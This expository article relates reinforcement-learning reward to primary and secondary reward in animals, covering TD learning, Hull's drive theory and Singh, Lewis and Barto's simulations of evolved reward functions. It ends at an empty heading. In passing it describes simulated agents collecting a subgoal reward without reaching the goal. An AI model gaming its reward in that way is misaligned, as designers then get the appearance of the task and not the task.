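# Reward in reinforcement learning and primary and secondary reward in animals

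## The proposed match between machine reward and animal reward

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns by trial and error. The agent takes actions, receives a number called reward that scores how things are going, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers took the word, and much of the idea behind it, from the psychology of animal learning, where a reward is something, such as food or water, that makes an animal repeat whatever led to it. Psychologists divide these rewards into primary and secondary. A primary reward works without training, so a hungry rat will come back for sugar water after its first taste. A secondary reward works only because of what the animal has learned. For example, the click of a feeder has no value to an untrained rat, but after the click has been followed by food enough times,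 the rat will press a lever just to hear it.

In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) match the terms of reinforcement learning to those used for animal reward. The reward that drives a learning program corresponds to an animal's primary rewards, which evolution hard-wired because they were relevant to reproductive success. The program's learned estimates of future reward correspond to secondary rewards. The paper was restating parallels that had originally motivated reinforcement learning, rather than reporting a finding. Neuroscientists also use these parallels to interpret the activity of dopamine neurons, brain cells that respond to reward. The parallels need to be checked case by case, both for real animals and for the AI systems that engineers now train with reward, and this requires exact terms.

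### The learning loop

A simulated mouse is in a corridor of four squares, numbered 1 to 4, with a food pellet in square 4. The mouse's state in this example is the number of its square. At each step the agent chooses an action, left or right. The simulation then moves the mouse and returns a reward signal of 1 if the mouse reaches the food, which ends the run, and 0 otherwise. The reward function is the rule that turns situations into reward signals. The agent's policy is its rule for picking an action in each state, such as "always go right", and learning means changing that policy.

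The agent's objective is the total reward over the future, with later reward counting for less than earlier reward. Write r₁ for the reward signal after the next step, r₂ for the one after that, and so on, and let γ (gamma), the discount factor, be a number between 0 and 1. The discounted sum is then

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.9, a mouse that starts in square 1 and always goes right collects 0 + 0 + 0.81 × 1, or 0.81. Starting from square 2 it collects 0.9, and from square 3, 1. These numbers are the values of the squares under that policy. The agent does not start with these values. It keeps an estimate for each square, and together the estimates are its value function, V.

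The estimates improve through a quantity known as the temporal-difference error, which the agent computes after every step:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here s is the state the agent has just left, s′ is the state it has just entered, and r is the reward signal it received on the way. V(s) and V(s′) are the agent's current estimates for the two states. If δ (delta) is positive, the step turned out better than the old estimate implied, and the agent raises V(s) by some fraction of δ. If δ is negative, the agent lowers V(s).

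Suppose every estimate starts at zero and the fraction is one half. On the first run that reaches the food, δ is zero until the last step, where it is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, so V(3) rises to 0.5. On the second run, moving from square 2 to square 3 earns no reward, but δ is 0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45 because the mouse has entered a square with a positive estimate. V(2) therefore rises to 0.225. The last step now gives a smaller error, 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Over further runs, the positive estimates spread back from the food toward the start of the corridor, until they settle at 0.81, 0.9 and 1 and every δ is zero.

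Barto (1995) explains in *Adaptive Critics and the Basal Ganglia* that a new guess can correct an old one because it includes one piece of fresh evidence, r. He compares this to "the blind being led by the slightly less blind". In the design he describes, δ also trains the policy. An action becomes more likely in a given state when a positive δ follows it, and less likely when a negative δ does. The mouse therefore learns to go right from square 2 even though that move itself never earns any reward.

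### Hull's drives

The animal side of the match draws heavily on the American psychologist Clark Hull, whose drive theory of the 1940s and early 1950s was among the most influential accounts of motivation. Hull started from homeostasis, the tendency of a body to keep its vital conditions roughly constant. A deficit, which Hull called a tissue need, produces a primary drive such as hunger or thirst. A drive in this sense measures how far the body is from the condition it needs. Drives energise behaviour, and a reduction in a drive reinforces the behaviour that produced it. For a hungry rat, then, the reward is strictly the fall in hunger. A neutral stimulus that regularly precedes such a fall becomes reinforcing itself, and this is secondary reinforcement. In Hull's theory, all behaviour stems from a primary drive, either directly or through this kind of learning.

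The theory could not easily account for animals that had no deficit to reduce, or that ignored the one they had. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, a longer treatment of the 2009 framework by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, reviews the evidence. Animals eagerly eat food that meets no apparent tissue need. Under some conditions, hungry rats would rather explore an unfamiliar space than eat, and they will endure shocks from an electrified grid to reach one. Monkeys press a bar for a chance to look out of a window.

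A defender of Hull could reply that exploring is a secondary reward, which animals come to like because it has led them to food. Two observations count against this. First, children explore very soon after birth, when exploring has had little chance to be paired with food or comfort. Second, a secondary reinforcer extinguishes, meaning that it loses its power unless the primary reward follows it at least occasionally, but the opportunity to explore keeps its power without this continued pairing. The second observation seems stronger, since the first depends on a guess about how much pairing a newborn would need.

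Another way to save the theory was to add drives to explore and to manipulate things. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, recounts the psychologist Robert White's 1959 objection that these additions would make the concept of a drive unrecognizable. Exploration does not arise from a tissue need. An exploring animal also seeks out novelty, so it appears to find an increase in the supposed drive rewarding. If the drive to explore fell to nothing, the animal would presumably be bored, which is unlikely to be rewarding.

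Hull's account of primary reward did not hold up, but Singh and colleagues keep his division between rewards that work by themselves and rewards that work by predicting others. They do not use bodily need to tell the two apart. Psychologists speak of intrinsic reward when an animal or a person does something for its own sake, such as playing or exploring. Singh and colleagues class intrinsic rewards as primary because they are present from the start of life and do not depend on earlier pairing with other rewards. Like food, they can also make whatever predicts them rewarding.

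### The match, item by item

The table below shows the correspondence Singh and colleagues propose between machine reward and animal reward. The last column gives their account of where the animal's version comes from.

| In a learning program | In an animal | Origin in the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | Primary reward | Evolution, over many generations |
| Learned value function | Secondary reward | Learning, within one lifetime |
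| Critic: whatever evaluates the agent's behaviour and issues the reward signal | Hard-wired evaluation | Evolution, over many generations |

The first two rows correspond to two parts of the formula for δ. In 1995 Barto divided it into primary reinforcement, r, and secondary reinforcement, γV(s′) − V(s). When the mouse enters square 3 on its second run, r is zero, so δ consists entirely of secondary reinforcement. Square 3 plays the same role as the feeder's click. If the experimenter takes the food away, the last step produces a negative δ on every run and V(3) falls back toward zero, much as a secondary reinforcer extinguishes in an animal.

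The formula also shows that the table's second row is slightly imprecise, because a rise in value acts as a reward but a high value alone does not. If the trained mouse stands still in square 3, where V is 1, each step gives δ = 0 + 0.9 × 1 − 1 = −0.1, a mild penalty even though this is the second-best place in the corridor. Barto correctly wrote in 2012 that an increase in the prediction of future reward acts as a reward. "Value function" in the table is shorthand for this increase.

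The theory of reinforcement learning provides almost no basis for judging the match proposed in the table, because its algorithms work the same way whatever the source of the reward signal, as long as the signal stays within bounds. Singh and colleagues consider this a strength, because one theory can cover hunger, curiosity and addictive drugs, but also a weakness, because it puts off the question of what reward is. The longer paper adds in a footnote that computational reinforcement learning "is not a theory of biological RL". Establishing that primary reward is the right counterpart of r therefore requires evidence about animals, not a theorem.

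### The critic and the adaptive critic

The third row of the table causes more confusion than the other two because the literature uses "critic" for two different things. The critic in the table issues the reward signal. It is outside the agent, and the agent's learning does not change it. The adaptive critic is the part of the agent that holds the value function, and it changes continually as the agent learns. Singh and colleagues warn readers not to confuse the two.

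The meaning of "critic" has changed over time. In 1995 Barto drew a box labelled "critic" that contained a fixed critic and an adaptive critic. The fixed critic assigned each sensory input the reinforcing effect that evolution had wired in, and the adaptive critic learned to predict what the fixed one would deliver later. The box as a whole output δ. In the later papers, "the critic" is the fixed component alone, and it is outside the agent. Many engineers still use "actor–critic" for a program in which one part chooses actions and another learns values, so their "critic" is the adaptive one.

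Changing the corridor shows how the critic and the adaptive critic differ. If the food moves from square 4 to square 1, the critic works as before and issues a 1 when the mouse reaches the food, but the adaptive critic is now wrong about every square and has to relearn the corridor. The corresponding test in an animal is whether a reward depends on the individual's experience.

Engineers deliberately chose the name "critic" over "teacher". As Barto explains, a teacher in machine learning supplies the correct action, while a critic only scores the action that the agent took. The mouse cannot tell from the number 1 that it should have gone right, so it has to find that out by trying both directions.

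### Where the critic sits in an animal

The usual diagram of reinforcement learning has two boxes, with actions going from the agent to the environment and states and rewards coming back. The critic, which assigns the reward, is inside the environment box. This is harmless for a program in a simulated corridor. But if the agent is a rat and the environment is its cage, the diagram implies that the rat's reward comes from the cage, with the feeder as critic. Singh and colleagues, following earlier writers, call this picture "seriously misleading" for anyone who wants to relate the framework to animals. The feeder only delivers pellets, and something in the rat has to turn them into a score.

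They fix this by dividing the environment in two. The external environment is the world beyond the animal's skin. The internal environment consists of the parts of the animal's body and brain that lie outside its learning system and supply that system with reward signals. It includes the critic. The agent is now only the component of the rat that learns from reward, rather than the whole rat. In the redrawn diagram, a larger outline marked "organism" encloses both the agent and the internal environment. Even the muscles are outside the agent, so the agent outputs "decisions", which the internal environment turns into actions on the world. Barto sketched an early version in 1995 and warned that identifying the learning component with the whole animal is deceptive.

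The critic is placed outside the agent, even though both are in the same skull, because the boundary between agent and environment marks the limit of what the learner can change at will. The critic has to be beyond that limit. If a rat's learning system could set its own reward signal, it could assign itself the maximum and would have nothing left to learn.

All of an animal's reward signals therefore come from inside the animal. Barto's examples of what may trigger one are a pat on the head, a drink of water when thirsty, and a memory with no outside prompt. So the line between inside and outside cannot separate ordinary rewards from intrinsic ones. Food is an external object, but its effect depends on how full the animal is. Curiosity seems internal, but it also depends on external objects, such as the mechanical puzzles that the psychologist Harry Harlow's monkeys worked on for hours for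 no other reward.

The new diagram does not change the mathematics, as Singh and colleagues say. It is also still a simplification, because it has one agent and one critic, while Barto allows that an animal might contain many learning agents, each perhaps with its own reward signal. The table makes the same simplification by referring to "the" reward signal.

### Juice and the signal it triggers

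The old diagram also encouraged people to treat reward as a thing, which is what the word means in everyday speech and in much of neuroscience. In the review *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, Schultz (2015), a neuroscientist who records from single neurons in monkeys, counts as a reward anything that makes an individual "come back for more", such as a drop of juice. The r in the formula, however, is a number, and its closest equivalent in an animal is the brain activity that the juice triggers. Singh and colleagues suggest that engineers should say "reward signal" instead of "reward".

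The difference matters because the same juice can produce different signals. Schultz points out that no sense organ has receptors for reward the way eyes have receptors for light. An animal sees, smells and tastes the juice, and the brain adds the value, so the value of the same object can change with deprivation and satiety. Read strictly, the first row of the table pairs the reward signal with the signal that a primary reward triggers, and the critic is whatever triggers that signal.

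### What rewards do now and why they exist

The table attributes two of its three rows to evolution. Schultz distinguishes between the immediate and evolutionary functions of reward. Experimenters can observe or try to infer the immediate functions, which he calls proximal. Rewards produce learning, attract animals and guide their choices, and give rise to pleasure. The evolutionary function, which he calls distal, is to increase fitness, that is, reproductive success. Selection connects the two. Animals whose brains made food, mates and offspring attractive left more descendants, and present-day animals have inherited such brains. A rat eats because it finds food rewarding, not because it is trying to have descendants, and it finds food rewarding because this helped its ancestors reproduce.

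According to Barto, a secondary reward becomes rewarding because it predicts primary reward, and a primary reward becomes rewarding because it predicts reproductive success. The first process takes place in one animal's lifetime and the second over many generations, so they pick up different regularities. If food tends to occur in places with certain fixed features, those features may become primary rewards. A particular location would not, unless it had provided food for many generations, so each animal must learn where the food is this year. In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues turn this division between evolution and individual learning into a hypothesis and test it with simulated animals.

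The evolutionary claim is hard to doubt as an explanation of why food and sex reward animals, but it gets weaker as the reward moves further from survival. Singh and colleagues say only that it is "likely" that evolution made play and exploration rewarding because they contributed to reproduction. Schultz extends the reasoning to jokes and poems, which may change a person's view of the world and so help in finding other food sources or mates. Perhaps they do, but one could give a similar explanation for almost any pleasure, and it would not show that selection acted on the pleasure itself. The claim is also about the past, so a reward that once served reproduction but no longer does would still be primary in the sense of the table.

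### Two meanings of "primary"

Singh and colleagues call a reward primary if it is built in, but Schultz calls it primary if it keeps the body in balance or serves reproduction, which covers food, drink, mating and the care of offspring. He warns that his use of "primary" has nothing to do with whether a reward is learned. Most primary rewards are learned, he writes, and he gives the example of foods, since an animal typically has to find out which things are food.

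Each definition makes some rewards primary that the other does not. A food that an animal has learned to eat is primary for Schultz because it nourishes. For Singh and colleagues it is secondary, to the extent that its appeal comes from what the animal learned from earlier meals. The reverse is true of wheel-running. Mice in the wild enter running wheels and run in them repeatedly with no other reward. Schultz classes such activities as nonprimary rewards because they neither feed the animal nor help it to mate. But he agrees that they need no pairing with any other reward, which is all Singh and colleagues require of a primary one. The dispute over wheel-running is therefore purely verbal, since both sides accept the same facts about the mouse.

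From here on, "primary reward" has the first meaning, something that rewards an animal without having been paired with another reward. Under this definition, it is not enough to call food a primary reward. A familiar food has a taste, a smell, a look and an effect on the body some time after the meal, and any of these may be innately rewarding while the others become rewarding through learning.

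## Why play is rewarding: simulated evolution of reward

In 1950 Harry Harlow described rhesus monkeys that worked for hours at complicated mechanical puzzles, although they got no food or anything else for solving them. Harlow concluded that monkeys must have a drive to manipulate objects. This labels the behaviour without explaining it, since solving a puzzle does not get a monkey food or a mate.

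Secondary reward does not explain play either, for the same reasons it does not explain exploration. Play appears soon after birth and does not fade when food stops following it.

Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that a suitably cautious explorer can forage more efficiently and escape more easily. But this usefulness alone does not explain why evolution would make exploring itself rewarding. An animal that found only food and mating rewarding could in principle learn to explore as a means to them, much as the simulated mouse learned to go right in a corridor where only the last square gave a reward.

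### The optimal reward function

Singh and colleagues made this question precise enough to compute. They fix an agent, meaning a particular learning method with its own senses and memory, and ask which reward function would make that agent most successful:

r* = argmax over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)]

R is the set of reward functions the agent could have, and r is one of them. To test r, the experimenter puts an agent with that reward function into an environment drawn at random from some range and lets the agent live out its life. The agent's history, h, is the record of everything it observes and does. The fitness function F maps this history to a single score, such as the number of offspring. 𝔼 is the average score over many such lives, each in a newly drawn environment, and argmax selects the r with the highest average, which is the optimal reward function, r*.

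The agent learns only from r and never observes F. One reward function in R, the fitness-based reward, rewards the agent directly for fitness. If fitness is the number of offspring, this function gives a reward of 1 at each birth and 0 at all other times.

Because R includes the fitness-based reward, the optimal reward function by definition does at least as well. Only experiments can show whether another reward function does better, by how much, and what it rewards.

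### Evolution outside, learning inside

The formula contains two nested searches. The outer search represents evolution and compares reward functions across many lives. The inner search is the agent's learning within each life, when it learns the values of states and actions under the reward function it was born with.

Singh and colleagues predicted that the outer search would produce primary reward, as evolution does in animals, and that the inner search would produce secondary reward, as individual learning does. They added that the outer search should also adapt to the agent's limitations, since the agent has them in every environment.

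David Ackley and Michael Littman built a similar arrangement in 1991. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each simulated creature had an innate evaluation network that stayed fixed for life and guided the learning of a second network, which chose its actions. *Learning to Win, Lose and Cooperate through Reward Signal Evolution* (2021) adds that the inherited rewards mutated, so fitness could rise over time. Singh and colleagues object that this work evolved secondary rewards directly and lacked a theoretical framework. The first objection is questionable because an inherited evaluation does not depend on pairing with another reward, which makes it primary.

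In their first two experiments, Singh and colleagues tested every reward function on a long list over many simulated lives and kept the one with the highest average fitness. They tried each one with a range of learning rates and exploration rates and counted only its best result, so no reward function lost merely because the agent's settings did not suit it. Unlike Ackley and Littman, they did not simulate a breeding population.

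### Hungry-Thirsty: a reward for water

The first experiment takes place on a grid of 36 squares, divided into four rooms by walls with gaps in them. One corner of the grid has food and another has water. These corners differ between environments but stay the same throughout an agent's life. Eating relieves an agent's hunger for one time step. Drinking relieves its thirst, which then has a 10% chance of returning on each later step.

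Fitness goes up by one for every step on which the agent is not hungry. Water adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent cannot eat, so the agent has to keep walking between the two corners. It will sometimes become thirsty again on the way.

The agents learn by Q-learning, a relative of the method in the corridor example that keeps a separate estimate for every action in every state. Each reward function assigns one number, between −1 and 1, to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 of these functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one was:

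| The agent is | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most because the agent is hungry almost all the time. While hungry, it loses an extra 0.04 on every step that it is also thirsty. In the bottom row, a full agent appears to be better off thirsty, but the agent is full so rarely that Singh and colleagues leave those moments out of their analysis.

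A fitness-based reward function cannot penalise thirst, because thirst is not part of the fitness score. Many functions outperformed the best fitness-based one, and all of them penalised thirst. Fitness peaked at a penalty of 0.04, and only a narrow range around that figure did better than no penalty. Under some of the other functions, avoiding thirst was so rewarding that agents kept drinking and did not eat often enough. A penalty of 0.04 is much smaller than the reward of 0.5 or 1 for a meal, but it applies on every step. With the discount factor of 0.99 used here, a loss of 0.04 on every future step adds up to 0.04 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 4.

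The fitness-based agents could have learned the value of water, since Q-learning provably finds the best policy given unlimited time. But an agent rewarded only for eating gets nothing when it drinks. The value of the meal has to spread back, square by square, along the route from the food to the water, and this happens only on trips where the agent reaches the food before it is thirsty again. With a thirst penalty, drinking improves the agent's reward immediately. The fitness-based functions that gave a positive number for eating and exactly zero for everything else performed worst. Singh and colleagues suspect that these agents explored too little. A small penalty on every hungry step makes actions the agent has already tried look worse than untried ones, so the agent tries something new, whereas a reward of zero does not have this effect.

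The agents that did well ended up with both primary and secondary reward. The outer search gave them a dislike of thirst that was the same in every environment. The route to the water differed between environments, and they had to learn it.

### Boxes: play before there is any food

The second experiment is closer to Harlow's experiments with monkeys. The grid is the same, but two of its corners now hold boxes, and a closed box contains food. When the agent opens a box, the box is half-open for one step and then fully open. The food is lost once the box is fully open, so the agent has to eat immediately after opening it. An open box closes again with a probability of one in ten per step. Fitness is the number of times the agent eats.

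In one version, which Singh and colleagues call the constant condition, the boxes contain food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the step condition, the agent lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half of its life, so nothing it does in that time can raise its fitness. Singh and colleagues tested 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes. The best ones were:

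| Situation | Constant condition | Step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Not hungry, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Not hungry, one box open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one box half-open, the other closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both boxes open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one box open, the other closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both boxes closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

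In both conditions, a hungry agent gets a higher reward when a box is half-open than in any other hungry state, and a box is half-open only if the agent has just opened it. In the constant condition this reward is positive. In the step condition it is −0.01 instead of −0.05, and this smaller loss is enough to make agents open boxes during the first half of their lives, 10,000 steps in which the boxes are always empty. The reward must be primary, because opening a box has never yet led to food in the agent's experience.

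By the time food appears, the agent knows where the boxes are and how to reach and open them, so its fitness starts rising at nearly its full rate. Agents with the best fitness-based reward have to start learning at that point. Until then they had received −0.01 on every step, whatever they did, so they had no reason to prefer boxes to walls.

The fitness-based agents also do worse when food is available from the start, for a different reason. They learn to wait beside one box until it closes, then open it and eat. Waiting works, but an agent gets more food by running back and forth between the boxes, because a box takes ten steps to close on average and the trip to the other box usually takes fewer. Agents with the best reward function do this. The fitness-based agents would probably learn to do the same if they lived long enough, but most don't.

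As with thirst, the reward can be too strong. Agents with some of the 54,000 reward functions kept both boxes open more of the time than agents with the best function did, but neglected to eat the food they had uncovered.

### Foraging: a reward for doing something different

In the third experiment, which appears only in the longer paper, the agent has a different limitation. The grid's nine squares form three parallel dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the agent eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The agent can see a worm only when they are on the same square, and it does not remember which ends it has recently checked.

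This agent does not use Q-learning. It counts how often each action in each square has led to each result, treats these frequencies as a map of the world, and at every step follows the best plan according to the map. Singh and colleagues gave it a reward with two parts:

reward = a × (1 if it has just eaten, otherwise 0) + b × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the agent last took the same action in the same state. If it repeats an action immediately, c is 1 and the second part is zero. When c is 10, the second part is 0.9 × b, and it keeps rising toward b as c grows. The experimenters then searched for the best values of a and b. The table shows the number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps, averaged over 200 lives.

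| Reward | a | b | Worms eaten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-based | 1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| None (the agent acts at random) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

An agent rewarded only for eating worms eats about one in its life, far fewer than an agent that gets no reward and wanders about. The first agent's map misleads it. If it finds its first worm at the end of the top corridor, its map then gives a 100% chance of a worm at that square. The agent returns, finds nothing, and lowers the estimate to one half, then to one third, and so on. The estimate never reaches zero, and the map shows no worms anywhere else, so the agent keeps going back to the one place where the new worm cannot be. Singh and colleagues say that the map makes the agent "hallucinate" food.

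An agent with the best reward has the same faulty map, but it soon gets less reward for repeating itself than for going somewhere else, so it keeps visiting all three corridors. Its 409 worms give it a reward of 0.147 each, or about 60 in total over its life, while a single action it has not taken for ten steps gives it 0.89. Nearly all its reward comes from variety, although only worms count toward its fitness.

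More time might help the fitness-based agent in the first two experiments, but it would not help in this one. Potential-based shaping would not help either. It adds extra reward that speeds up learning without changing which policy is best, but under the faulty map the best policy is the problem, so the agent needs a lasting reward for doing something else.

### A difference of degree

Singh and colleagues conclude from these results that play and exploration are primary rewards of the same kind as food, but affect fitness less directly. The difference is one of degree, with no clear boundary between ordinary and intrinsic reward. Eating raises the fitness score immediately, while opening an empty box raises it thousands of steps later, through what the agent has learned. They point out that even sex only predicts the survival of an animal's genes, though more closely than childhood play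 does.

The argument seems sound when applied to the learning system. The agent in the Boxes experiment receives one number per step, with no indication of whether it came from food or play. Psychologists may still have good reasons to separate the two. For instance, hunger goes away after a meal, while curiosity may follow other rules. But such differences would lie in the critic that produces the reward signal, not in how the animal learns from it.

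The results also qualify the common advice, given in Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning, that designers should use the reward signal to communicate what the agent should achieve, not how. The best reward functions in these experiments did reward particular ways of reaching the goal, namely drinking, opening boxes and varying the route. Singh and colleagues still recommend the textbook's rule to anyone who sets rewards by hand, because agents often learn to collect the reward for a subgoal without ever reaching the goal. Some of their own agents did this by drinking too much or opening too many boxes, and finding the amounts that worked took an extensive search.

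### What an animal cannot work out for itself

In all three experiments, the fitness-based reward fails because the agent is limited, for example by a life too short to learn in or a memory too poor to search with. An ideal agent would need no other reward. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels (2006) had reached a similar conclusion using a different approach. In *Information, evolution and utility*, they ask why people want anything besides successful descendants if evolution selects only for descendants.

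In their model, an animal faces a single decision, such as whether to eat something. If it eats, it survives to reproduce with probability p, and if it does not, with probability q. Evolution would favour eating whenever p is greater than q. The animal does not know these probabilities, so it estimates the difference between them from what it can observe. Call this estimate d. The animal places a value of 1 on surviving to reproduce and an extra value y on the act of eating, and it eats if

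y + d > 0

If the animal's estimates are perfect, the best y is zero, because pleasure in eating could only distort a correct decision. Otherwise, zero is best only by coincidence. Suppose that eating would raise the chance of survival by five percentage points, but the animal has never been through a famine and estimates d at −0.02. It refuses the food if y is zero but eats if y is 0.05. Even with y at 0.05, it stays away if a dangerous rival is guarding the food and d is −0.3. A built-in taste for food corrects the animal's small mistakes while still letting it act on strong evidence.

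Samuelson and Swinkels argue that evolution can give animals useful desires far more easily than better judgment. If animals differ in how much they like carrots, selection will favour whichever degree of liking works best, however complicated the chemistry behind it. To make an animal understand that chemistry, evolution would have to give it innate knowledge of vitamin A and its effects on the body. Similarly, mutations can easily strengthen a sexual urge, but could hardly produce an animal that knows that a random sexual encounter leads to a successful birth about 2% of the time. The animal cannot learn such things in time either. Samuelson and Swinkels cite a complementary argument made by the economist Arthur Robson in 2001 that an animal rewarded only for producing descendants would have too few births to learn from.

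The same reasoning predicts which acts evolution will not make rewarding in themselves. The built-in value of an act should cover only the part of its benefit that the animal does not already take into account. For example, an animal that likes sex and knows which behaviour leads to it does not need a separate taste for courtship. This adds to the match between machine and animal reward by suggesting where primary reward should stop and secondary reward take over. Play fits the pattern because a young animal cannot know what its games will be good for.

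The animal in this model makes one choice and learns nothing. Its "utility" is whatever it maximises when choosing, which is not quite the same as a signal that trains it. The model therefore matches Singh and colleagues' account only in its general reason for rewarding intermediate acts, and it does not confirm their simulations.

### How much the experimenters decided in advance

An automatic search found the reward functions, but people chose the options it searched. In the Boxes experiment, a reward function could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes. Singh and colleagues included the boxes to make a reward for playing with them possible. For the foraging agent, they chose a single measure of novelty because they expected it to help, and the search only set its weight. Barto and colleagues describe another form of curiosity, due to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber,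 in which an agent earns reward when its predictions improve. The search could not have found this form because it was not among the options. The experiments show that a reward for novelty can benefit an agent overall, but they do not show curiosity evolving without researchers first supplying it as an option.

The division of labour between evolution and learning is also partly built into the design. None of the reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty or Boxes could depend on the agent's location, so only learning could discover where the food was. This weakens the result less than it might seem to, because the food was in different corners in different lives, and a built-in preference for one corner would have been useless in most of them. But a simulation was not needed to show that the agent had to learn where the food was.

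Singh and colleagues also say they set the rate at which boxes close so that running between them would be worthwhile, and they chose the fitness score. They note that they could have replaced eating with procreation, but this is true only because in the simulation the two would be the same event under different names. In real animals, the link between eating a meal and having grandchildren is indirect and uncertain.

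A more serious gap is that an exhaustive search shows which reward function selection would favour, but not whether mutation and inheritance would ever produce it. Later simulations partly fill this gap. In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship* (2025), agents inherit the weights of their reward function and learn during their lives. They lose energy by moving, and they die when it runs out or, with some probability, as they age. Selection happens through births and deaths, so no experimenter has to rank the agents by a score, but the designers still decide which events can be rewarding.

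*Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* points out that in a real population, one animal's success depends on what the others are doing, and the others are evolving too. Reward functions may therefore keep changing and never settle on an optimum. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, similarly argues that fixed reward functions limit how far agents can adapt as their surroundings change. Singh and colleagues can speak of an optimal reward function because they fix the range of environments in advance. They could fairly reply, as they note in a footnote, that their argument requires only that some reward functions do better than others.

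The search also changes only the reward and holds the agent constant, whereas evolution can change both. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that reward-driven learning comes first, because it reliably moves animals toward fitter behaviour, and that mutations then let other kinds of information influence how they learn. Selection keeps the mutations that help, and the species gradually comes to depend less on reward. By this account, evolution might have given the foraging agent a better memory instead of a reward for novelty.

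The simulations show that selection for feeding alone can favour animals that enjoy things other than feeding, and they show in detail how this works. They don't establish that this is why Harlow's monkeys liked puzzles, which depends on how monkeys actually evolved. Comparisons between species would give more direct evidence. For example, the explanation would gain support if animals whose food moves around turned out to be more curious than those whose food stays put.

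### Where does the fitness score come from?

Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, raise a more fundamental objection. They write that attributing the origin of reward to evolution "only passes the explanatory burden one level deeper". Reinforcement learning takes reward for granted. Theories based on bodily need explain reward by the levels the body tries to maintain, and evolution in turn has to explain those levels. But evolution already presupposes creatures that survive and copy themselves, and it has no goals of its own from which theirs could come. Hamidi and Deacon think the chain of explanation ends only in physics, with an account of how matter first came to maintain and reproduce itself. Their candidate is a pair of chemical processes, each of which maintains the conditions the other needs.

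One objection is that the fitness function is an input to the framework, not a result. This is true, since somebody wrote it down in the simulations. But the explanation of why the monkeys find play rewarding does not seem to depend on where the fitness function came from. It is enough that animals with some reward functions leave more descendants than animals with others, which can happen without evolution having a goal. The objection has more force against the larger claim that evolution explains why animals have goals at all. The 2009 paper's title, *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, may suggest that claim, but its argument does not depend on it.

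Hamidi and Deacon's second criticism is of the idea of a single score. Evolution produces both grass and grasshoppers, and there is no scale on which one is the better solution. Organisms also tend to do well enough rather than as well as possible. These points count against treating all of evolution as one optimisation, but they matter less within one species in one habitat, where animals with different reward functions do compete. This is the situation the formula describes.

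### Evolved rewards for deep learning agents

Engineers have since used the framework as a design tool, replacing fitness with the score on a task. They had to abandon the exhaustive search because it does not scale, as *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods* (2018) notes. Some researchers instead evolved small computer programs that calculate the reward, according to the survey *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Others, as in *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), put adjustable numbers into the reward function and tuned them to raise the agent's score over its whole lifetime.

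*Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) tests whether a reward function found by search also works outside the environment it was selected in. It takes a reward function selected from a small set of drives, tries it on a task not used in the selection, and then exposes it to an exploit absent from the original environment. The question matters for animals too, since the formula predicts good results only in the environments where the reward was selected.

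Animals find different things rewarding at different ages, and Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Developmental Reward Schedules in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the reward function of artificial agents change with age too. The agents were neural networks that had to solve small grid puzzles, such as finding a key, unlocking a door and reaching a target square. They always received a reward for success, plus small rewards for causing any change at all ("agency"), for visiting unfamiliar states ("novelty") and for being close to the goal ("reactivity"). Fifteen numbers set how the weights of these extra rewards rose and fell during training. Four evolutionary algorithms searched for the best values, scoring each set only by how well the trained agent solved the puzzle.

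On the harder puzzle, agents with the success reward alone, the equivalent of a fitness-based reward, scored 0.668 on average. Agents with the four evolved schedules all scored higher, between 0.672 and 0.744. On the easier puzzle, the success reward alone gave an average of 0.871. One evolved schedule raised this to 0.902 and another lowered it to 0.755. The other two lowered it to 0.266, because seven out of ten agents never solved the puzzle.

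These gains are modest, and the scores varied by around 0.1 between training runs, so some of the differences may be noise. Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not test them for statistical significance, judging ten runs per condition too few. The failures on the easier puzzle probably arose because this search trained every candidate from the same random starting point, whereas the formula for r* averages over many lives. The search could therefore pick a schedule that happened to suit only that starting point. Still, as in the earlier simulations, extra rewards helped most reliably where the agent did poorly without them.

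The experiment also included a schedule modelled on human development, in which newborns first discover that their actions have effects, older infants are drawn to novelty, and adolescents become especially sensitive to reward. Agents that received the extra rewards in this order scored zero on both puzzles, as did agents that received all three equally throughout. The reason is unclear because Nadelsticher Ruvalcaba did not remove the extra rewards one at a time. All the evolved schedules began with novelty as the strongest of the three. This may have more to do with grid puzzles than with childhood, because an agent that can already move and pick up keys has little to gain from discovering that its actions have effects, while a newborn has to learn to control its limbs.

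## Juice and dopamine: what the brain's signal carries

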